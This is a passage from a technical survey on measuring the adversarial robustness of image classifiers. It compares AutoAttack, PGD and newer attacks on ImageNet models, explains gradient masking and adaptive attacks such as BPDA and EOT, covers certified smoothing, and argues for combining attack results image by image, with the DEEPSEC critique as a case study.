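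In the one exception, robust accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack, compared with 52.81% in the original paper. The original evaluation used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or up to 36,000 gradient steps per image. AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of that result with at most 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries.

Targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, on its own, gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 45 of the 49 models, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy did so for only 21.

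Only two of the 49 were ImageNet models, and neither model's accuracy collapsed. The table gives the accuracy after each attack, in percent. The $\ell_2$ budget of 3 applies to pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| | $\ell_\infty$ model, $\epsilon = 4/255$ | $\ell_2$ model, $\epsilon = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.4 | 55.3 |
| Originally reported under attack | 33.38 | 35.09 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 31.0 | 31.5 |
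| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 27.7 | 28.3 |
| Targeted FAB | 28.4 | 28.5 |
| Square Attack | 46.8 | 46.6 |
| All four together | 27.6 | 28.3 |

The original figures were too high by 5.8 and 6.8 points. The sampling margin for AutoAttack's 1,000 images is about 2.8 points, so a different choice of images could probably explain only part of the gap. All 13 drops above 10 points were on CIFAR-10 or handwritten digits, so they show how badly researchers can misjudge a defence but not how often this happens on ImageNet.

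### Weaker and stronger attacks on the same ImageNet models

More recent comparisons cover more robust ImageNet models. Reznik and colleagues list results for 100-step PGD and AutoAttack at 4/255 on the same 1,000 images:

| Model | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 46.5% | 42.2% | 4.3 points |
| ViT-B | 52.2% | 49.7% | 2.5 points |
| ConvNeXt-L | 61.7% | 60.1% | 1.6 points |
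| Swin-L | 63.9% | 62.3% | 1.6 points |

PGD found most of the errors that AutoAttack found, but it overstated accuracy most for the weakest model, ResNet-101. As a result, Swin-L's lead over ResNet-101 appeared to be 17.4 points instead of 20.1.

Running PGD and subtracting a few points is not a reliable way to estimate a model's accuracy under AutoAttack. In Xie and colleagues' results, accuracy under AutoAttack was between 2.0 and 3.6 points lower than under 100-step PGD with cross-entropy for ten of the 11 ImageNet models. For the eleventh, which they label "Mixing", it was more than nine points lower, at 58.31% instead of 67.55%. Mixing led the best Swin-L in the comparison by eight points under PGD but by only one point under AutoAttack. An evaluator who had run only PGD could not have known which model needed the larger correction.

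A better loss removes most of the gap without a large set of attacks. Xie and colleagues' Probability Margin Attack maximises $p_{\max} - p_y$, where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the strongest wrong label and $p_y$ that of the correct one. It optimises one of the two terms first, then their difference. With 100 steps it came within 0.16 points of AutoAttack on the same ten ImageNet models and within 0.34 on "Mixing". Adding targeted Auto-PGD made it stronger than AutoAttack on all 11 models by 0.03 to 0.09 points, or at most nine more errors per 10,000 images.

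*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) recorded the smallest perturbation with which each attack fooled the model on each image, instead of testing all attacks at a single perturbation limit. It allowed up to 2,000 forward and backward passes. An attack scores 100 if, on every image, it matches the smallest perturbation found by any of the attacks. The ImageNet test used 5,000 images, one undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained models.

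Targeted Auto-PGD had the highest score for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, at 99.2. No attack reached 100, so even targeted Auto-PGD missed some smaller perturbations that other attacks found. None of the top-ranked attacks for any norm used a fixed step size, but the basic iterative method, essentially PGD without the random start, still scored 98. In the CIFAR-10 part of the study, the single-step method scored only 62.9, compared with 97.6 for targeted Auto-PGD.

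The score also depended heavily on which implementation Cinà and colleagues ran. Untargeted Auto-PGD scored 97 on ImageNet in one software library and 39.1 in the attack's original code. They point out that the library uses the DLR loss by default and the original uses cross-entropy. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two losses gave results within a point of each other on ten of Xie and colleagues' 11 models. To make a result reproducible, the evaluator needs to report the library, its version and the loss as well as the name of the attack.

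In May 2026, Liu and colleagues published Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), an attack that addresses high-loss pictures that fail to fool the model. It first lowers the probability of the correct label, then pushes down the second-largest probability, the third-largest and so on, which leaves more probability for the strongest wrong label. The team tested six ImageNet models at 8/255, twice the standard budget, with 100 steps per attack.

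Liu and colleagues report "attack success rates", but these include images that the model got wrong before the attack, so they are really total error. Their Swin-L has a "success rate" of 21.38% with no attack at all. Subtracting their figures from 100% gives the model's accuracy:

| Attack on Swin-L at 8/255 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 78.62% |
| PGD | 32.68% |
| Auto-PGD | 31.95% |
| SDM | 29.69% |
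| AutoAttack | 29.48% |

SDM was stronger than PGD and Auto-PGD on all six models, beating PGD by an average of 1.7 points and Auto-PGD by 1.2. It came within 0.21 points of AutoAttack on the Swin-L, the only model on which Liu and colleagues ran both. SDM is a promising attack that needs little compute, but these results use a larger perturbation budget than most ImageNet scores do.

### Computing cost

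*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on one H100, a high-end GPU, to test 1,000 images on a defended Swin-L, or about 19 seconds per image. At that rate, RobustBench's 5,000 images would take 27 hours and the full ImageNet validation set more than 11 days.

Smaller and less robust models take much less time to test. Croce and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on 5,000 images in 1.6 hours, or just over a second per image, using an older V100 processor. The network is small, and it classified only about a quarter of the images correctly under attack. AutoAttack spends the most time on these images because only they go through all four of its attacks. Repeating the whole evaluation with different random seeds is hardly worthwhile, because the ResNet-18's robust accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.01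 points over four runs.

The newer attacks are much faster than AutoAttack. Liu and colleagues report that SDM took 3.12 hours on an L40S GPU, while AutoAttack took 111.92 hours. Xie and colleagues' combination of two attacks took about a quarter of AutoAttack's time.

An evaluator can also save time by running the faster attacks first. If 100 steps of PGD already reduce a model to 10% accuracy, a stronger attack can only lower that figure, and there is little reason to run one for days to find out by how much. The slower attack is needed when accuracy is still high under PGD.

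## Checking that a defence does more than block gradients

A defended model can score well under a strong attack simply because the attack had no usable gradient to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking. Images that fool the model still exist within the budget, and an attacker who finds another way to search for them will succeed. The oversized logits described earlier were a mild case, and a different loss function was enough to fix it. Other cases need an adaptive attack, which an evaluator designs for one defence after studying how it works.

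Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those defences completely and one partly. The other two papers used adversarial training or a close variant, and their results held up.

### How defences block gradients, and how attackers recover them

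Many defences put a preprocessing step $g$ in front of the classifier $f$, so the whole model computes $f(g(x))$. If $g$ involves rounding, as JPEG compression does, it has no useful derivative. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to one of eight levels (0, 36, 73, 109, 146 and so on). Every value from 92 to 127 then becomes 109. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move from its starting point. But raising a pixel from 126 to 128 changes its rounded value from 109 to 146, so rounding can also turn a very small change into a large one.

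Athalye and colleagues get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence on the forward pass, and so works with the model's actual output. When it computes the gradient on the backward pass, it replaces $g$ with a smooth stand-in. Most preprocessing leaves a picture looking much the same, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the simplest stand-in is a function that changes nothing:

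$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

This gradient is only approximate, so the attack often needs more steps. The attack must also use the replacement only in the backward pass. Against some defences, using it in the forward pass too made the attack many times weaker or completely ineffective.

Randomness causes a different problem. If the defence crops or resizes each picture by a random amount, every gradient describes one random version of the model, and a perturbation that fools this version may fail on the next. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random draws $t_1, \dots, t_k$:

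$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(f(t_j(x)), y)$$

Averaging gradients over $k = 10$ random draws takes ten times as much computation per step. A 2018 defence that randomly switched off parts of the network was originally tested with a single gradient step. Averaging over ten draws and fixing a numerical fault in the gradients reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% at about 8/255.

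The third source is very deep computation. Some defences run an optimisation loop on the picture before classifying it, feeding a network's output back in many times. The gradient through such a loop is a product of many factors. Over 100 rounds, a factor of 0.9 per round shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 makes it grow almost 14,000-fold.

Here the attacker can use reparameterisation, which means finding a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. The attacker then searches over $z$ instead of pixel values and submits the picture $x' = h(z)$. Since $f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$, the attacker can leave the loop out of the calculation. The attacker still has to keep $h(z)$ within the budget around the original picture, and finding a suitable $h$ may be hard.

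RobustBench accepts only defences that generally have nonzero gradients, use no randomness and contain no optimisation loop. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without becoming much more robust, unless they come with a proof of robustness. The rules make standardised testing possible, but they exclude some families of defences from the leaderboard.

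### Two ImageNet defences from 2018

Chuan Guo and colleagues tried to remove perturbations by transforming the picture. They tested five methods:

- cropping and rescaling;
- reducing the number of brightness levels;
- JPEG compression;
- dropping random pixels and filling them in smoothly;
- rebuilding the picture from small patches of clean images.

The best of these defences, used with an ordinary ResNet-50, kept more than 60% top-1 accuracy under the strongest attack Guo's team tried. The team did not manage a successful white-box attack, and they thought the defence's hidden randomness was an important reason.

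Athalye and colleagues reproduced these results on another network, InceptionV3. They then attacked cropping with EOT, the brightness levels and JPEG with BPDA, and the last two methods with both techniques. The accuracy of the strongest defence fell to 0%.

They did this at the smallest budget that Guo's team had considered, an $\ell_2$ perturbation about 1% as long as the picture itself. On pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, that is a typical change of about 0.005, or 1.3/255. (The paper's summary table gives 0.005. Its text gives 0.05, which doesn't fit the 1% figure and is probably a slip.)

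Cihang Xie and colleagues relied on randomness alone. Their defence resized a 299 by 299 pixel image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position on a blank square 331 pixels wide, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Their strongest attack was built to fool a small fixed set of these combinations and left 32.8% accuracy. That figure covers only images the model originally classified correctly. For a network with InceptionV3's 78% clean accuracy, it would be about 26% of all images.

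Xie's team dismissed an attack on many more combinations as "computationally impossible". EOT draws a few new combinations at each step instead of covering them all, and the perturbation gradually becomes effective against nearly any of them. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce the accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at a perturbation size of 0.031, or about 8/255. They counted an attack as successful only if the model made the mistake in all ten random draws.

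Both re-tests used 1,000 images and a randomly chosen target class for each. The targeted attacks succeeded on every image, so an untargeted attack would also have reduced accuracy to zero. But if they had succeeded on only 40% of the images, accuracy under an untargeted attack could have been anywhere from 0 to 60%. A low targeted success rate is therefore very weak evidence for a defence.

### Adversarial logit pairing

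Gradient masking can also arise in a model with no rounding, randomness or loop. In 2018, Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed adversarial logit pairing, which adds to adversarial training a penalty that grows with the difference between the logits for a picture and its attacked copy. This pushes the model to treat the two alike. Kannan et al. reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted PGD at 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier defence.

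The model trained with logit pairing kept only 0.6% accuracy under Engstrom and colleagues' targeted attack, which was just PGD with many more steps. Logit pairing had made the loss bumpier around each picture, so a short run got stuck before it reached the altered pictures that fool the model.

An undefended model's accuracy can't fall below zero, so the defence improved on it by at most 0.6 percentage points. This is the main published case of a defended ImageNet model that is barely more accurate under attack than an undefended one. The attack budget of 16/255 was four times today's standard, and the model may have kept more accuracy at 4/255. But the headline claim was about robustness at 16/255, and the model had almost none there.

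### Purification and compression

PixelDefend, an early purification defence, used a generative model to search near each image for a more probable version, then classified that version instead. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255, and thought that vanishing gradients and the amount of computation needed ruled out an attack on the whole system. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to bypass the vanishing gradients and reduced the accuracy to 9%.

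Attacks on Defense-GAN, which replaces each picture with the closest one that an image generator can produce, were less successful. The first used misclassified pictures that the generator could produce, which a perfect version of the defence would have passed on unchanged. But the real defence searches imperfectly, and its errors disrupted the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded only 45% of the time. These tests used handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify than ImageNet pictures.

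Diffusion purification is the modern version of the idea, and researchers have applied it to ImageNet. It adds random noise to the picture, then produces a clean one with a diffusion model, which is an image generator trained to remove noise little by little. The defence therefore combines randomness with a very deep computation. If it takes 100 denoising steps and the attacker averages gradients over 20 random draws in each of 200 rounds of PGD, the attack needs 400,000 forward passes through the diffusion model for each image, plus the backward passes.

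Exact gradients and many draws take a lot of compute, so evaluators are tempted to use approximate gradients or very few draws, which makes the measured accuracy too high. Later adaptive attacks that computed gradients through the whole chain found lower accuracy than the original evaluations, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence isn't more robust because breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

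Researchers have also returned to compression defences, using neural networks in place of JPEG. Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, compared JPEG with two learned compressors, ELIC and HiFiC, in front of undefended classifiers. They used ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes and ran each attack twice, once using gradients from the classifier alone and once using gradients through both the compressor and the classifier. The table gives the accuracy at 4/255 under a basic iterative attack.

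| Defence | ResNet-50, compressor ignored | ResNet-50, compressor included | ViT-B, compressor ignored | ViT-B, compressor included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | n/a | 4% | n/a |
| JPEG | 99% | 28% | 90% | 11% |
| HiFiC | 97% | 38% | 99% | 26% |
| ELIC | 98% | 54% | 98% | 50% |

Räber and colleagues call the runs in which the attacker ignores the compressor "black-box", but the attacker still knows the classifier completely. The attacks are made against the undefended model and then transferred to the defended one. A reader who saw only those columns would think that compression was a successful defence.

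The accuracies in the better columns are probably too high as well, because the attack ran for only ten steps and left even the undefended models with 4 to 6% accuracy. At 8/255, the ResNet-50 scores fell to between 20% and 28%. Räber and colleagues found the same general pattern on 1,000 images from all the ImageNet classes, but accuracy was lower throughout, including on unattacked images.

Learned compression reportedly remains substantially effective against a white-box attacker, with further gains from compressing a picture several times in a row. The extra rounds may make the classifier more robust, but they also lengthen the chain of computations that the gradient must pass through, and gradient masking would also improve results against a ten-step attack. Longer attacks with several loss functions would help separate the two explanations.

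### MeanSparse

MeanSparse, the modification behind the Swin-L in the worked example, changes the inside of the network. Amini and colleagues start with an adversarially trained model and freeze its weights. They run the training images through it once to find the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel, which is one group of the network's internal features. They then insert an operation before the activation functions that flattens small variations around the mean:

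$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}} - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\mu = 0.2$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, every feature between 0 and 0.4 becomes 0.2, while a feature of 0.5 stays unchanged. If a channel's values follow a bell curve, this replaces about 16% of them with the mean. Amini and colleagues reason that values near the mean are common and therefore carry little information, so the model can ignore their variations with little loss, which leaves the attacker less to exploit.

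MeanSparse's output is constant inside the flattened band, so the gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients, and they tried to show that masking didn't explain the improvement, using two tests on a small ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, at 8/255. Under Square Attack, which needs no gradients, MeanSparse with $\alpha = 0.2$ raised accuracy from 57.37% to 60.30%. They also designed an adaptive form of PGD that penalised changes to features inside the band, to steer the perturbation through features that MeanSparse doesn't block. Accuracy under this attack was 53.56%, two points above the 51.56% of the model without MeanSparse.

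Neither test shows conclusively that the defence does more than block gradients. Square Attack relies on changes in the model's output scores, and the defence may hide some of these by flattening small internal changes. The adaptive attack avoids the blocked features, but an attacker might do better by pushing those features out of the band. BPDA makes this possible by treating the operation, on the backward pass, as if it left its input unchanged.

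RobustBench lists results for Auto-PGD combined with BPDA on two CIFAR-10 models and one CIFAR-100 model. The last row gives the corresponding ImageNet figures.

| Model | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, lowest listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
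| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

In all three CIFAR cases, the apparent gain disappeared, and the modified model scored slightly below the original it was meant to improve. The comparison is reasonably fair even though the original models didn't face BPDA, because they have no flattened band to bypass and AutoAttack already includes Auto-PGD.

The ImageNet score of 58.92% very probably comes from the same test. Croce and colleagues don't name the attack they used, but their software's tables list the score in the column that holds the BPDA results for CIFAR. A second ImageNet model, a ConvNeXt-L, follows the pattern, scoring 58.48% before the modification and 58.22% after. Wang and colleagues also use the lower figures for both models. On this evidence, MeanSparse adds no robustness on ImageNet, and 62.12% should not count as a record.

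### Warning signs

Several simple checks can expose masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspicious:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack is probably getting stuck.
- A black-box or transferred attack does better than a white-box one. For example, a CIFAR-10 defence called thermometer encoding, combined with adversarial training, kept 80% under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% under a transferred one. BPDA later brought it down to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone.
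- Accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited. With a budget of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient-based attack missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- A much larger budget barely increases the attack's success.

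The logit-pairing case suggests one more check, which is to keep adding steps until the accuracy stops falling.

A model can pass such checks and still have masked gradients. In Amini and colleagues' tests with $\alpha = 0.2$, Auto-PGD reduced the MeanSparse ResNet-18's accuracy to 50.37%, about ten points lower than Square Attack did, so the white-box attack appeared to be working. Accuracy also fell steadily as the perturbation budget grew, to 13.41% at 16/255. RobustBench's automatic check did not mark the MeanSparse results as potentially unreliable either. The check correctly flagged a defence based on a neural differential equation, whose CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% after someone added an attack transferred from the model it was built on.

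A more direct test checks the attack instead of the defence. The evaluator replaces the model's final layer with one built so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack, so any failure must be due to the attack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, applied this test to the attack from the original evaluation of a defence that combines predictions from noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions, and it passed only 60% of the time.

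They then built a stronger attack in stages, on 100 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD transferred from a copy with simple averaging | 32.6% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% |
| The same with more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% |

The largest single improvements came from using a plain average in place of the defence's unusual way of combining predictions, and from tuning the attack at the end. Every technique was already known. Zhang and colleagues say that breaking a new defence now mostly takes careful use of existing methods, so designers have little excuse not to try them first.

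Evaluators can also make a defence look weaker than it is. In the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report, a bug allowed perturbations ten times the limit, because each stage measured its budget from the previous stage's output. They now save the attacked pictures and check them with a separate program. Anyone who reports that a defence has failed should do the same.

### Certified accuracy

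Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certified methods give a lower bound because they count only the images for which they can prove that the label stays correct under attack. RobustBench lists one small CIFAR-10 network with 32.24% provable accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its true worst-case accuracy at 8/255 lies between those figures. Few other models have bounds this close. The tradeoff is that the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

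For ImageNet the best-known certified method is randomized smoothing. The model classifies many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the correct label wins with probability at least $p > 1/2$, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius $R$ is 0.64 on pixel values from 0 to 1. The evaluator has to estimate $p$ from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

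In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues certified 49% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. In 2022, a team including Nicholas Carlini raised this to 71% by cleaning the noisy copies of each image with a diffusion model before classifying them. Diffusion purification also uses a diffusion model, but the certified method comes with a proof that covers every attack within the radius, including adaptive ones.

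That 71% looks better than the scores of most adversarially trained models at the standard budget, but the two are not comparable. If an attacker moves all 150,528 values of a picture by 4/255, the perturbation's $\ell_2$ length is

$$\frac{4}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 6.1$$

or about twelve times the certified radius. Put the other way round, a radius of 0.5 guarantees protection only against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to about 0.33/255, a third of one brightness step.

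Randomized smoothing cannot easily close this gap. Even if the classifier labels all 100,000 noisy copies of an image correctly, the evaluator can certify a radius of only about $3.8\sigma$ at 99.9% confidence, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. A radius of 6.1 would require $\sigma = 1.6$, which is larger than the range from black to white.

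## Combining several attacks image by image

An evaluator who runs several attacks on one model gets a success rate for each, but readers usually want a single number. The three common ways to compute it can give very different values from the same results.

Suppose an evaluator runs $k$ attacks on $n$ images that the model labels correctly before any attack. Let $e_{ij}$ be 1 if attack $j$ makes the model mislabel image $i$, and 0 otherwise. The success rate of attack $j$ is $s_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_{ij}$.

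| Summary | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_j s_j$ | Average over the attacks |
| Best single attack | $\max_j s_j$ | Success rate of the most successful attack |
| Per-image rate | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j e_{ij}$ | Share of images lost to at least one attack |

Here is an invented example with ten images and three attacks, where × marks an image that the attack turns into an error:

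| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | × | × | × | × | × | – | – | – | – | – | 50% |
| B | – | – | – | – | × | × | × | – | – | – | 30% |
| C | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | × | – | – | 10% |
| At least one | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | – | – | 80% |

The three attacks have a mean success rate of 30%, the best single attack succeeds on 50% of images, and at least one attack succeeds on 80%. Subtracting these rates from 100% would give the same model an accuracy under attack of 70%, 50% or 20%. Only the 20% fits the definition of robust accuracy, because a white-box attacker can try all three attacks on each image and use whichever works.

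The mean success rate is never higher than the best single attack's rate, which is never higher than the per-image rate. Even the per-image rate may be too low, since a fourth attack might succeed on images 9 and 10.

The mean also falls when the evaluator adds a useless attack. A fourth attack that fooled the model on none of the ten images would lower it from 30% to 22.5%, so the model would look more robust after more testing. The other two summaries would stay the same.

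If a paper gives only the success rate of each attack, readers can work out a range for the per-image rate but not its exact value. The per-image rate is at least the largest success rate and at most the sum of them all, or 100% if the sum is higher. In the example, the range is 50% to 90%.

### Attack bundling and its limiting case

*New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) calls combining attacks image by image "bundling". It describes an addition to CleverHans, a software library for testing models against adversarial examples, and criticises two kinds of table that were common in papers at the time.

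One kind lists only an error rate for each attack. In Goodfellow's invented example, a model has 1% error without an attack and 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. An attacker would use the third, though a reader may be impressed that the model withstood the other two. The mean error under attack, about 38%, would also hide most of the failure.

The other kind adds a column with the highest error rate. This column shows the failure in the example, but it can still miss nearly all of the accuracy loss. Suppose each of $k$ attacks fools the model on a different $1/k$ of the images. With 100 attacks, the mean and highest success rates are both 1%, even though every image is misclassified under one of the attacks. As $k$ grows, both rates approach zero, while the per-image rate, which counts an image as lost if any attack succeeds, stays at 100%.

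Real attacks overlap far more than this, because some images are easy for almost any attack. In a small test on handwritten digits, Goodfellow combined a 1,000-step PGD attack with a 40-step one and random noise. The combination was only slightly stronger than the 1,000-step attack alone. Adding several random restarts of each attack helped more. Using restarts is also a form of bundling, so averaging the success rate over them would hide accuracy loss just as averaging over attacks does.

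### How to combine the results

As in AutoAttack, each attack needs to run only on the images that survived the earlier ones. In the ten-image example, attack A runs on all ten images, B on the five that survive A, and C on the three that survive both. That takes 18 runs instead of 30. Running the attacks in the order C, B, A would take 25 runs and leave the same two images.

An evaluator who also wants to compare the attacks has to run each one on the full set, where attack C succeeds on one image in ten instead of one in three.

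Every attack must use the same norm and budget. Otherwise the combined figure describes an attacker who isn't held to one set of limits. A single attack that exceeds the budget can invalidate the per-image rate, even if all the others stay within it.

The same method covers several budgets at once if the evaluator records, for each image, the smallest perturbation that fooled the model under any attack. If attack A needs 3/255 and attack B needs 1.5/255, the image counts as misclassified at every budget from 1.5/255 upwards. Sorting the images by this number gives the robust accuracy at every budget. Dong and colleagues plotted robust accuracy against budget for each attack separately and found that the ranking of two defences can also change with the number of attack steps. If the attacks are combined and each is run for as long as possible, the comparison no longer depends on a chosen number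 of steps.

### How much difference it makes

Carlini and colleagues advise reporting success image by image, which they consider strictly more useful than reporting it attack by attack. But they concede that the most successful single attack often gives a result very close to the per-image one.

The ImageNet results in the AutoAttack paper support this. On the adversarially trained model at 4/255, the other three attacks succeeded on only one of 1,000 images where the strongest attack failed. Averaging accuracy over the four attacks would have given 33.5% instead of the combined 27.6%, mainly because Square Attack was much weaker than the rest.

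So on a model like this one, an evaluator with one excellent attack loses little by reporting it alone. But nobody knows in advance which attack will be excellent on a new defence. If the defence blocks some attacks on some images and different attacks on other images, the gap between the best single attack and the combination could be much larger, and an evaluator could detect it only from the per-image results.

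Image-by-image results also help compare defences. Carlini and colleagues warn against conclusions such as "defence 1 is better against attack X, and defence 2 is better against attack Y", especially when one of the attacks is weak. Combining both attacks on each image gives one number per defence, which can be compared directly.

Image-by-image results can also expose gradient masking. A gradient-free attack may succeed less often than PGD overall but still fool the model on many images where PGD failed. Carlini and colleagues expect very few such images, and recommend examining them to learn why the gradient-based attack missed them. For the same reason, the attacks should be of different kinds, since adding the basic iterative method to PGD, for example, does little.

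### DEEPSEC and the average over attacks

In 2019, Xiang Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences. They ran many attacks against many defences and judged each defence by its average result. NAT, a weak form of adversarial training, had the highest "average security" on CIFAR-10.

Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, objected to NAT being ranked first. Earlier attacks had shown that NAT was less accurate than PGD-based adversarial training under every distance measure. Three features of DEEPSEC's method could produce such a ranking.

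The first was the averaging, since a defence that stops several weak attacks can look strong on average even if one strong attack defeats it completely. Carlini also found that some of DEEPSEC's attacks were weaker than they should have been. DEEPSEC reported a 30.4% success rate for the fast gradient sign method on handwritten digits, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model. A badly implemented attack lowers the average success rate, but it doesn't affect the rate for the best single attack or the per-image rate if a stronger attack breaks the same images.

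DEEPSEC also averaged over attacks with different distance measures, so its scores describe an attacker who chooses attacks at random, which no real attacker would do. Carlini explained that this attacker first picks a norm, with a 50% chance of $\ell_\infty$, 45% of $\ell_2$ and 5% of $\ell_0$ (which counts the altered pixels), and then picks a random attack for that norm. A score of 60% would mean that the attacker fails 60% of the time.

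Finally, DEEPSEC computed the attacks on undefended models and tested the resulting images on the defended ones. These were transferred attacks, although the paper called its setting white-box. This also distorted the comparison between attacks, because DEEPSEC tested only images that had fooled the undefended model. Against PGD adversarial training, the LLC attack had a 39% success rate and its stronger iterative version, ILLC, had 16.3%. But LLC was tested on 134 images and ILLC on 1,000, so LLC fooled the defended model about 52 times and ILLC 163 times.

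Ling's team replied in the GitHub thread *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (Carlini, 2019). They accepted that security is about the worst case, but argued that people also care about relative or statistical security. For example, most people consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, though neither is safe from every attack. They added that PGD adversarial training is more robust only within the budget it was trained for.

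Carlini replied that relative robustness can be measured by worst-case accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of about 8/255, PGD adversarial training kept roughly 45% accuracy and PixelDefend kept 9%. Neither defense is secure in an absolute sense, but adversarial training is clearly better.

The Windows comparison doesn't justify DEEPSEC's average, which depended on which attacks the team had chosen to implement. The comparison is persuasive because people have some idea of how often each system is attacked successfully in practice. The team is right about the training budget, but that is a reason to report each norm and budget separately.

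The second exchange was about the transferred attacks. *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (Carlini, 2019) compared testing defenses with them to testing a new processor that stores bytes in an unusual order. Existing malware would fail on the processor, but only until someone rewrote the malware.

Ling's team pointed out that their paper had openly assumed an attacker who was unaware of the defence. They also argued that an adaptive attack depends on its designer's skill, and that nobody can prove it is the best one. That is true, and it is why measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, but attacks that ignore the defence make that bound looser.

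Carlini granted that results on transferred attacks can be informative, but asked the team to state in the abstract and conclusions that the attacks were transferred. Carlini said this mattered because a speaker at another security conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that existing defences work in the white-box setting.

### An ImageNet average over 34 attacks

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, tested eight undefended ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. One was trained on labelled images, and the other seven were self-supervised, meaning they learned mostly without labels. The study reports accuracy under 34 attacks and then averages it.

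The table gives accuracy in percent. The PGD column shows accuracy under a 40-step $\ell_\infty$ attack. The study lists the attack's budget as 1, which presumably means 1/255, since a budget of 1 on the 0–1 scale would let the attack turn an image into any other.

| Model | No attack | Average over 34 attacks | PGD, budget 1 | CW | EADEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 71.20 | 36.48 | 1.19 | 0.18 | 0 |
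| BYOL | 74.57 | 38.94 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 |
| DINO | 75.28 | 34.16 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| MoCoV3 | 74.57 | 40.53 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0 |
| SimCLR | 68.90 | 32.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Supervised | 76.13 | 34.50 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0 |
| SwAV | 75.27 | 32.56 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| VICReg | 71.26 | 36.98 | 1.20 | 0.19 | 0 |

All eight models average between 32% and 41%, and EADEN alone reduces the accuracy of each to zero. The per-image rate over all 34 attacks is therefore 100% for every model, regardless of the results of the other 33.

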